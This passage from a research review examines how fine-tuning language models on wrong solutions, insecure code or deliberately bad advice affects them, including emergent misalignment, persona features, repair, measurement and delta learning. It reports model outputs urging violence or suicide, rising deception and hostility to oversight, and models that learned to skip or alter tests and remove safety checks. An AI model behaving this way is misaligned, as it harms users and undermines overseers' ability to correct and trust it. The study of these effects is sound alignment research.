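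In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) prepared SFT data for an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics and programming problems. They found that wrong solutions to easy problems interfered with the model's learning, but wrong solutions to difficult problems did no apparent harm and may even have helped. Since most of their problems were difficult, they kept every response, right or wrong, in the final set of 1.5 million examples.

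They suggest that errors on hard problems encourage the model to explore. A less interesting possibility is that removing wrong solutions leaves fewer examples of hard problems in the dataset. If a teacher solves a problem once in 16 attempts, filtering removes 15 of the 16 traces, but it keeps all 16 for a problem the teacher always solves. A model trained on unfiltered data may benefit from the extra examples of hard problems despite the errors.

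Harder problems don't always make better training data, though. When Hou and colleagues trained on one correct solution per problem, general reasoning was better after training on about 10,000 problems that their model could sometimes solve during reinforcement learning than on about 15,600 that included ones it never solved. Difficulty alone therefore probably doesn't explain Tian and colleagues' results.

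### Wrong traces from weaker teachers

When the teacher is weak, more of its wrong answers are likely to be real mistakes. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used small Qwen2.5 models as teachers for larger ones. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had taught each teacher to write out its reasoning, and each answered every training problem once. The student then imitated all the reasoning traces, only the correct ones, or only the wrong ones. The figures below are percentages averaged over four mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

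| Student | Teacher | Before training | Wrong traces | All traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.71 | 43.77 | 45.57 | 50.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.91 | 50.28 | 50.02 | 53.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.92 | 55.94 | 58.73 | 59.83 |

Imitating wrong solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score by 13 points, even though its teacher was a much smaller model. Correct solutions raised it by 20 points, and they also helped the other two students more than wrong ones did. Across the three students, wrong solutions produced between 65% and 83% of the improvement that correct solutions did.

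Some of the smallest student's gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Its GPQA score was 14% before training, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and rose to 36% after training on wrong traces. On the four mathematics tests alone, wrong traces raised its average from 34.9% to 45.8%, about half the improvement from correct traces, which raised it to 55.1%.

The correct and wrong sets also contain different problems, because each teacher answered each problem only once. The sets differ in size too. The 14-billion-parameter teacher solves about 81% of the problems on a similar test, so it probably produced far fewer wrong traces than correct ones. Training on the wrong traces still gave its student 81% of the improvement.

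Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. To support this, they trained the 7-billion-parameter student on traces from a 32-billion-parameter model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The student scored 67.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 71.2% after training on traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, even though the larger teacher outperformed the smaller one on some of the tests.

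### How much of a wrong solution is right

Hou and colleagues sampled 10,000 wrong solutions from each of two datasets and had two language models grade the intermediate steps. Qwen3-32B rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 82%. The researchers checked 200 of each model's grades by hand and disagreed with 3 of Qwen3-32B's and 15 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's.

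A mostly correct solution can still contain a mistake that makes its answer wrong, but SFT gives that step no extra weight. If 60 tokens of a 3,000-token solution are faulty, 98% of the tokens the model learns to imitate are still correct.

The same team also measured the effect of adding wrong solutions to a large SFT dataset. During reinforcement learning, their model had attempted each problem eight times. They built one SFT dataset with as many correct solutions to each problem as the model had produced in those attempts, for a total of 39,623. A second dataset also matched the number of wrong solutions, which added 98,641. Fine-tuning on the second dataset trained the model to imitate wrong solutions that reinforcement learning would have penalised.

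Adding the wrong solutions improved general reasoning slightly. Training on the full dataset, with solutions written by the model trained with reinforcement learning, raised the average over 12 tests from 33.8% to 43.7%. Reinforcement learning itself reached 43.8%. Three passes over the correct solutions alone gave a lower average than the full dataset, so extra computation does not fully explain the gain from adding the wrong ones.

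To test whether correct solutions would have worked even better, Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions, or a tenth, with new correct ones. The average was 43.4%, which can't be distinguished from the average without the swap because each has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Replacing all the wrong solutions might have made a visible difference. The choice of teacher mattered more than this swap, since the average was only 36.7% when all the solutions came from Qwen3-14B.

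### Wrong answers to logic puzzles

Some wrong answers are partly right even without any reasoning steps. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from the characters' statements. The models were trained on up to 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty, with either the answer alone or the answer and the steps leading to it.

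Fine-tuning on only wrong answers still improved Llama3-8B's accuracy on new puzzles, but not GPT-4o-mini's. Training on faulty reasoning steps could also improve accuracy.

An answer counts as correct only if it identifies every character, so a wrong answer to a five-character puzzle can still get four of them right. A wrong answer also shows the model which names to list and how to describe them. Llama3-8B may have learned from this partial information.

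GPT-4o-mini may have gained less because it could already lay out an answer, or because it learned the errors more thoroughly. When trained on correct data, it came close to 100% accuracy on its training puzzles. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, however, because Llama3-8B trained for 50 passes and GPT-4o-mini for only 5.

### Putting errors into correct solutions

In all these comparisons, it is uncertain how wrong the wrong traces are. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, avoided this problem by inserting errors into correct solutions. They used GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems, and OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. A program changed one equation in a solution, for instance by multiplying where the original divided, then recalculated every later step that depended on it. The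 wording and layout stayed the same.

They varied the kind of error (six types), its position (the first or last equation) and the share of solutions affected (10% to 100%). They also varied the steps and the final answer separately, so either or both could be wrong. Including a run on the original solutions, this made 361 SFT configurations.

Errors in the training solutions greatly reduced accuracy when everything else was held nearly constant. After training on the original solutions, the model solved 43.61% of test problems in at least one of two attempts. When every solution contained an error, the average over all configurations was 13.80%. The untrained model solved 21.99% in a single attempt, so training only on solutions with errors made the model worse than it was before training. In the worst configuration, accuracy was close to zero.

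The damage depended on where the error was:

- **Correct steps, wrong answer** did the most harm.
- **Wrong steps, wrong answer** did less, even though more of the solution was wrong.
- **Wrong steps, correct answer** did the least.

This order makes sense if the model learns how the answer relates to the steps. When a mistake runs through the whole solution, the final answer still follows from the last step. A model that imitates such solutions learns to copy its last result into the answer, which makes the answer correct whenever its steps are correct. If the training solutions instead have correct steps followed by an unrelated number, the model learns to ignore its own result. This habit is especially harmful because the test counts only the final answer.

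Errors in the first equation were also worse than errors in the last. An early error spreads through the rest of the solution, while a late one leaves most of the steps intact. Naturally occurring wrong traces also have mostly correct steps, so they may be closer to solutions with a late error.

Misra and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on each of these models, rewarding correct answers to the original problems. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst configuration ended 1.83 points below the model trained on correct solutions. Accuracy after SFT barely correlated with accuracy after reinforcement learning.

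Training on an even smaller dataset, eight three-line examples with nonsensical arithmetic such as 655 + 115 = 26, gave better results. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% when SFT had used the full set of correct solutions and 35.00% without SFT. The eight examples taught the model where to put its reasoning and its answer but can't have taught it any mathematics, so this format was apparently what it needed before reinforcement learning could work well.

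These results come from one small model and one set of easy problems. Misra and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their experiment doesn't rule out that wrong traces help on other subjects. It does show that errors can be very harmful when the rest of the solution stays the same.

### What a control has to change

A reasoning trace whose final answer is marked wrong can still be useful for training. Its steps may be mostly sound, its layout is intact, and the answer may be correct but misgraded. If a model fine-tuned on wrong traces performs as well as one fine-tuned on correct traces, we can conclude at most that selecting traces by their final answer made little difference.

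A better test of that selection would use the same problems for the correct and wrong solutions. A researcher could sample, say, 16 solutions to each problem, keep the problems with at least one correct and one wrong solution, and pair each correct solution with a wrong one of similar length. Checking the reference answers again would remove most of the misgraded solutions. On tests in other formats, the researcher should report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

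A control that tests whether sound reasoning matters has to change the reasoning steps. Misra and colleagues' corrupted solutions change the steps and keep the problem, layout and approximate length the same. But the model also learns the errors, so, as with swapped pairs, the gap between the run on correct solutions and the run on corrupted ones is larger than the contribution of correct steps.

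Testing how much the final answer contributes needs a different change. Replacing the answer with a wrong number teaches the model to contradict its own steps, which is harmful in itself. Leaving the answer's tokens out of the SFT loss would remove their direct influence without teaching that contradiction. The model would still need to learn where to write its answer, and adding a few examples in the style of the three-line sums to both runs could teach it that.

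## Imitating harmful advice and insecure code

The experiments on wrong solutions measured accuracy, but training on bad answers can also change how a model responds to unrelated questions. Researchers studying emergent misalignment cause this change deliberately to create a model organism, and use separate runs on good or neutral data as controls.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the replies didn't mention the flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reproduces an example in which the user wants to copy a file under a new name. The code in the reply does this but also lets every user of the computer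 change the copy.

The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The main test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would wish for. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes incoherent answers.

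The same training data have much less effect on many open models. In a 2025 study cited in Kaplan's (2026) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Craig Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same data, the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions was 0.00.

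Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

- **Secure code.** The replies contain code without the flaws. If a model trained on them stays aligned, then fine-tuning on Python code is not enough to cause the effect.
- **Educational insecure code.** The replies are the same as in the main dataset, but the users explicitly ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. If this model stays aligned, then learning to write vulnerable code is not enough either.

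Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The educational control is more informative because the two insecure datasets differ only in their requests. SFT computes its loss on the reply only, so training on either dataset raises the probability of exactly the same text. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model learns something from the mismatch between an innocent request and a harmful reply.

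Both controls have weaknesses. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the secure replies as answers to the same requests as the insecure ones, but Domingues and colleagues report that the two datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. The secure control therefore matches the insecure data in subject and format but not in the individual requests, so differences between the requests could contribute to the effect.

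Models trained on the educational control can show misalignment when the test prompts resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this control and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note to each question saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was legitimate, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code may therefore limit misalignment to similar contexts rather than prevent it.

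### Good and bad advice from the same author

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, has better-matched controls. It covered eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions on each subject, then a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each question. The good and bad answers therefore came from the same model, unlike those in many preference datasets.

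They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts. Under a stricter definition than before, an answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the incorrect datasets caused substantial misalignment and none of the correct ones did. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The results were similar across subjects, so even deliberately wrong answers about mathematics changed the model's behaviour outside mathematics.

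Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, even though the obviously incorrect answers were often cartoonishly bad, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. The models also misbehaved in different ways, with those trained on subtle errors recommending illegal acts less often.

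Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by having OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini write its own answers and rewarding the inaccurate ones. The model became misaligned even though it learned only from a score for each answer and had no harmful text to imitate. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on a hidden trace of the author's intentions in the wording of GPT-4o's bad answers.

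### Diluting the bad data

A model may also become misaligned when only some of its training answers are bad. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect ones. Subtly incorrect health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the examples, while insecure code mixed with secure code had to make up 75%.

Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, using user prompts from HH-RLHF and replies written by GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to no more than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was already 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

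The choice of benign data may explain why the standard questions revealed misalignment in one experiment and not the other. When the training data mixes secure and insecure code, the requests give little indication of which kind of reply to write. But a model trained on insecure code and chat can learn to write harmful replies to coding requests and harmless ones to everything else. The eight standard questions look like chat, so they elicit the harmless behaviour.

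Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They call this conditional misalignment. It also occurred with inoculation prompts, which are instructions added during training that make the bad behaviour seem acceptable.

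Given these results, a model trained on a dataset with a small share of bad responses may look aligned in a test because the test prompts don't resemble the bad examples.

### Repairing the model

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good data. Training on 140 examples of secure code, in 35 updates of four examples each, reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although the original training had nothing to do with health. Models repaired with secure code were less likely to keep writing insecure code than those repaired with health advice. Good data from another subject may therefore reduce the broad misalignment while leaving more of the behaviour the model was originally trained to produce.

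Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misalignment after a much longer repair, in which they fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 10,000 harmless chat examples. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked for a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten of 2,400, so the longer repair had removed most of the conditional misalignment too. It may matter that the good data came after the insecure code, because a model that trains on both at once has more opportunity to learn when to use each.

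### Bad answers written by people

Unlike the rejected responses in ordinary datasets, the bad answers in these experiments were deliberately bad, and nearly all came from a model. So Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material written by people, including insecure functions from public software projects and poor answers to mathematics questions. For comparison, they used secure functions and good answers.

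The models gave misaligned answers, sometimes after only five to ten updates, but they also became incoherent. When Wang and colleagues kept only models whose incoherence was below a set limit, misalignment was under 1% for every dataset. The bad datasets caused only slightly more misalignment than the good ones, and not consistently. Even training on harmless Python functions could lead to misaligned answers. One model trained this way told a user to deter a neighbour by urinating on the lawn every morning.

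Most of this looks like a side effect of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suspected that training on off-policy data was the cause, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in four of the datasets with as few changes as possible. Many of the edits were barely noticeable, but models trained on the edited replies were less incoherent and less misaligned.

The one exception was an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. About 7% of this model's answers were misaligned before any further fine-tuning, and around half of those recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data as much as tripled the misalignment rate while the model remained coherent. The misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, so the fine-tuning had amplified an existing fault rather than created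 a general one.

These results don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data, partly because the controls were weaker than those for synthetic advice. The mathematics datasets contained 5,039 bad answers and 3,516 good ones. In a third pair of datasets, on general questions, examples counted as "bad" because they lacked context or broke content rules, not because the answers were poor. A fairer test would pair good and bad human answers to the same questions.

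### Persona features

To find out what changes inside a misaligned model, Wang and colleagues compared its activations with those of the original model. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from a prompt to its next token. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each token's activations down into a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 64 out of 2.1 million.

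The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the test prompts, and rank the features by how much their average activity increased.
2. Take the top 1,000 and add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether the model becomes misaligned.
3. Subtract the most effective directions from the fine-tuned models' activations, to see whether misalignment falls.
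4. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, to work out what it represents.

This left ten features. The most effective responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or to deliberately bad advice.

They suggest that the original model learned many characters from its training text, including some harmful ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes all 6,000 wrong answers more likely at once, whereas the model would otherwise have to learn each one separately. The model also takes on the character's other habits, so it misbehaves on unrelated questions too.

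Reasoning models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" before responding, which fits this account. The toxic persona feature also became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, before the standard tests detected any misalignment. The human-written data hardly affected this feature, which is further evidence that the models trained on that data had a different problem.

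The experiments show that adding features can cause misalignment and subtracting them can reduce it, but not that a single character explains it. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not give more factually wrong answers, whereas the fine-tuned models did both to varying degrees. No single feature of the ten reproduced any fine-tuned model's behaviour. The toxic persona feature's activity also separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features partly by how much their activity increased in the same misaligned models.

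### Controls that use the same prompts

Domingues and colleagues tested the controls more widely in November 2026 with EMERGE, a benchmark that applies one training procedure to eight open models and 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Every dataset except insecure code has a benign control with the same prompts and aligned answers. The benchmark tests for eight kinds of misbehaviour, with about 400 prompts for each, and leaves out prompts on the subject of the training data.

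For each behaviour, the benchmark measures how far fine-tuning moved the model towards the worst possible rate:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

Here $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ in the original model and $r_b(M')$ is the rate after fine-tuning. If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 80%, the increase is half of the largest possible increase, so $\Delta_b = 0.5$. A negative value means the model improved.

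| Behaviour | Bad data | Benign control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hostility to human oversight and similar attitudes | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Flattery and agreement with users' errors | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
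| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Average over behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

The controls stayed close to zero on most behaviours, so fine-tuning on these subjects and prompts did little harm by itself. This is good evidence that the content of the bad answers caused most of the misalignment.

The benign answers made the models less deceptive than they had been, so the 0.543 difference in deception combines harm from the bad data with a benefit from the good data. The swapped pairs in Geng and colleagues' heading experiment had the same problem. To measure the harm alone, we would need comparison answers that leave deception unchanged.

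When Domingues and colleagues trained Ministral-3-14B on secure code, its average shift was 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Unlike the other controls, the secure-code dataset has different prompts from its harmful counterpart, and the researchers consider the shift a possible effect of fine-tuning on code in general. The other seven models did not react this way, so the secure-code control still has some use, but it can't isolate the effect of the security flaws.

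Loss of ability explains little of the overall result. Models trained on bad data lost an average of 1.36 percentage points on general tests, while the controls gained 0.14. Ministral is again a possible exception, since it had both the largest shift in behaviour and an average loss of 6.67 points.

The benchmark also shows that a single misalignment rate can miss large differences in behaviour. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions but shifted deception by an average of 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

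Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their error bars don't include variation between random seeds. This should affect the average over 13 datasets fairly little, but a surprising result for one model on one dataset, such as Ministral's, may not recur with a different seed.

### Calibrating the measurement

Even a well-matched control is of little use if the test is too noisy to detect a difference. Suppose a model's misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. If each rate comes from 1,000 independent answers, the difference has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so the 0.5-point rise could easily be chance.

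In an October 2026 study, Kaplan treats this as a calibration problem. He uses the term "disposition drift" for changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as its willingness to accept shutdown. To measure this drift, he wrote 60 questions about self-interest and human oversight, each in six wordings, and added 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so he counts them as one observation in the statistical analysis.

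Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and found no difference, as expected. He then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying the harmful share from 0% to 100%. The run with no harmful advice is a negative control for the effects of fine-tuning on medical text. The run with only harmful advice is a positive control, because earlier work had shown that these data cause misalignment. The mixtures in between show how much harmful data is needed for the test to detect a change.

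The harmful advice caused a much larger shift than the correct advice. The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, but self-interest and acceptance of oversight did.

The positive control also showed that tests can miss the effects of harmful training data when the model reasons before answering. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning first, its answers looked like those of the control until more than three quarters of the training data was harmful, and the change became visible at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased, and measurements of its internal activations showed the same trend. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it wasn't covering up bad intentions. It seems to have overridden the changed tendencies. Even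 meaningless text in place of the reasoning hid part of the change, although Kaplan is less sure of that estimate.

Scoring answers about self-interest and oversight requires judgment, and Kaplan decided himself which answers counted as aligned. He counted hedged or conditional answers as not aligned, so his rates are not comparable with the share of openly malicious answers in the other studies.

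### A new character or a return to the base model?

Giordani argues that fine-tuning weakens the model's earlier safety training rather than bringing out a harmful character. In his account, the model moves back towards its base version, which had learned only to continue text. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model built from it, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code.

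When an answer began "I wish I could", the chat model favoured words such as "help" and "provide". The misaligned and base models spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase". They also gave similar probabilities to a reply about killing people, both much higher than the chat model's. The misaligned model resembled the chat model in the early layers and became more like the base model in the later ones.

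This evidence fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that the model returned to its base state. A model that is less certain of its next word will give more probability to many unusual replies, harmful or not. The internal comparison measured movement along just one line, from the base model to the chat model. A model could move back along that line while also changing in a direction the comparison didn't measure.

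Giordani also compared the gradients (the directions in which training would push the parameters) from insecure code and from its educational version, which has identical replies. After he subtracted the mean from each example's gradient, gradients from the two datasets often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. He concludes that the model responds to the intention implied by the request as well as to the text of the reply.

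Subtracting the mean may have produced part of the opposition. Suppose the two datasets give the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Their mean is $(10, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a similarity of −1. If Giordani took the mean over both datasets, his result shows that the gradients differ systematically, but it doesn't show that training would push the model in opposite directions.

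Wang and colleagues' model without safety training is evidence against the simplest version of the erosion theory. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o, although it had much less safety training to lose. If losing that training were enough to cause broad misalignment, this model should have been broadly misaligned before fine-tuning, but it misbehaved only on a few kinds of request. A defender of the theory could reply that the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and that fine-tuning might have eroded this instead.

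In both accounts, the harmful behaviour was already possible before fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues trace it to characters the model learned from its pretraining text. The accounts differ on whether fine-tuning strengthens a harmful tendency or weakens a restraint. One test would be to ask the base model the standard questions in a chat format. If fine-tuning only removes restraints, the misaligned model's answers should not be much worse than the base model's.

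### An effect of the dataset?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that both accounts pay too little attention to the training data. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned six models, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and scored the answers for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

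Before training begins, the distance therefore predicts where misalignment will appear. But Li and colleagues first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so the prediction for any one prompt would be less accurate.

They also kept the content of the training data and changed its format, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions that returned it. On average, data in code format produced about half as much misalignment. This fits the finding about distance, because the standard questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code. It may also help explain why insecure code had less effect than bad advice in the OpenAI study.

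Li and colleagues offer two arguments against a general harmful character. First, they extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from several fine-tuned models. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing a model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. These results are a serious problem for any theory in which all bad datasets strengthen the same feature.

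The second argument compares fine-tuning with an instruction to act evil. Across four models, distance from the training data predicted harmfulness after fine-tuning (an average correlation of −0.75) but not after the instruction (−0.08). However, the correlation after the instruction varied widely between models. For Olmo it was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning, while for Gemma it was +0.69. The near-zero average therefore doesn't show that distance is irrelevant to the instruction's effect.

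A weaker version of the persona account could still be true despite both arguments. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. Different datasets could then strengthen different personas, each most active on prompts similar to its training data. This version fits both the fishing-trip and distance results, but it is harder to refute because almost any pattern of behaviour could count as another conditional persona.

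### How fragile is the result?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect and its repair are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase. The safe advice appeared to reverse this within 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice had almost no effect.

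The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to a similar length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The apparent recovery and resistance to renewed misalignment had therefore depended heavily on answer length. The team also found no consistent link between misalignment and sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had proposed as a sign of it.

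This criticism applies more to the repair than to the original effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Their experiments cover one base model, and most use a single dataset. Still, using the same prompts for good and bad answers, as EMERGE does, doesn't guarantee that the answers are equally long. Wang and colleagues' repair with fewer than 200 examples would be more convincing if the good answers were as long as the bad ones.

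### How good a model organism is it?

The evidence is strong that fine-tuning on deliberately harmful answers can cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found this misalignment in every subject they tried, and fine-tuning on aligned answers to the same prompts caused almost none across the eight models in EMERGE. Bad advice is a better choice for new experiments than the original insecure code because it produces a stronger effect and its controls use the same prompts.

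How strongly the trait appears still depends on the model and the test. Average shifts in EMERGE ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low figure may be due to the training method rather than natural resistance. The method adjusted the attention layers in only a quarter of Qwen's network. A researcher who finds no misalignment should therefore run a positive control on the same model, test prompts that resemble the training data, and switch off any reasoning before concluding that the data were harmless.

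The organism is a reasonable model of a poisoned dataset, in which someone has planted plausible but harmful answers, but a poorer model of cheating on programming tasks. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated on its tests, for instance by altering or skipping them. The trained model scored 0% for misalignment on the main questions, but it became more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

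It is also weak evidence about the rejected half of an ordinary preference dataset, where most errors are accidental. In the OpenAI study, accidental human errors did not produce the broad, coherent misalignment that deliberate ones did. But a dataset could cause misalignment if even 5% of its responses are systematically harmful. Dubiński and colleagues found that a mixture with 5% insecure code still caused misalignment when the prompt asked for a Python string.

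## Swapping weak preference pairs: the delta learning experiments

Preference training can improve a model even when both responses in each pair are no better than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues tested this in 2025, using swapped pairs as negative controls to check that the improvement depended on which response was labeled as preferred. Both responses are usually honest attempts at the task, unlike the deliberately harmful answers that lead to emergent misalignment.

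### The hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality within a pair the delta. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on any scale that a researcher wants to raise. According to the delta learning hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

- **Low absolute quality.** The preferred response is no better than the model can already manage, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does nothing.
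- **Gain beyond the data.** Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the preferred response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a few successes would confirm it and a failure on another dataset would not refute it. It is harder to establish how common these pairs are and what the delta must consist of.

### Counting bold headings

The simplest test is the heading experiment described earlier, in which quality means the number of bold section headings in a response. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer prompts with a specified number of headings, checked the counts with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples.

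| Training | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO, swapped | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO, equal | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with two or three headings lowered its heading count, as expected. DPO on the same responses raised the count far beyond anything in the data. In one example, it rose from 5 to 89 because the model put nearly every word in bold. This is an improvement only by the chosen measure, but it shows that the model learned to add headings rather than match the number in the training responses.

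The control with equal pairs rules out a general effect of preference training. But the two responses in an equal pair don't differ in any consistent way, so this training may have changed the model very little. The control with swapped pairs addresses that doubt, because it contains exactly the same contrast as the main run. If any consistent contrast could make the model break down into strings of bold words, swapping should have done so too, but the headings almost disappeared instead.

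The SFT result is odd, because imitating responses with nine headings should not lead a model to average 24.6. A few responses that kept adding headings may have raised the average, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

### A difference in general quality

The second experiment uses ordinary answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its smaller relative Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which each answered 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's, so the preferred responses could not be better than what it already wrote. The smaller model must sometimes have written the better answer, which adds some label noise.

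| Training of the 8B model | Average of eight benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | IFEval (exact instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 24.3 | 76.3 |
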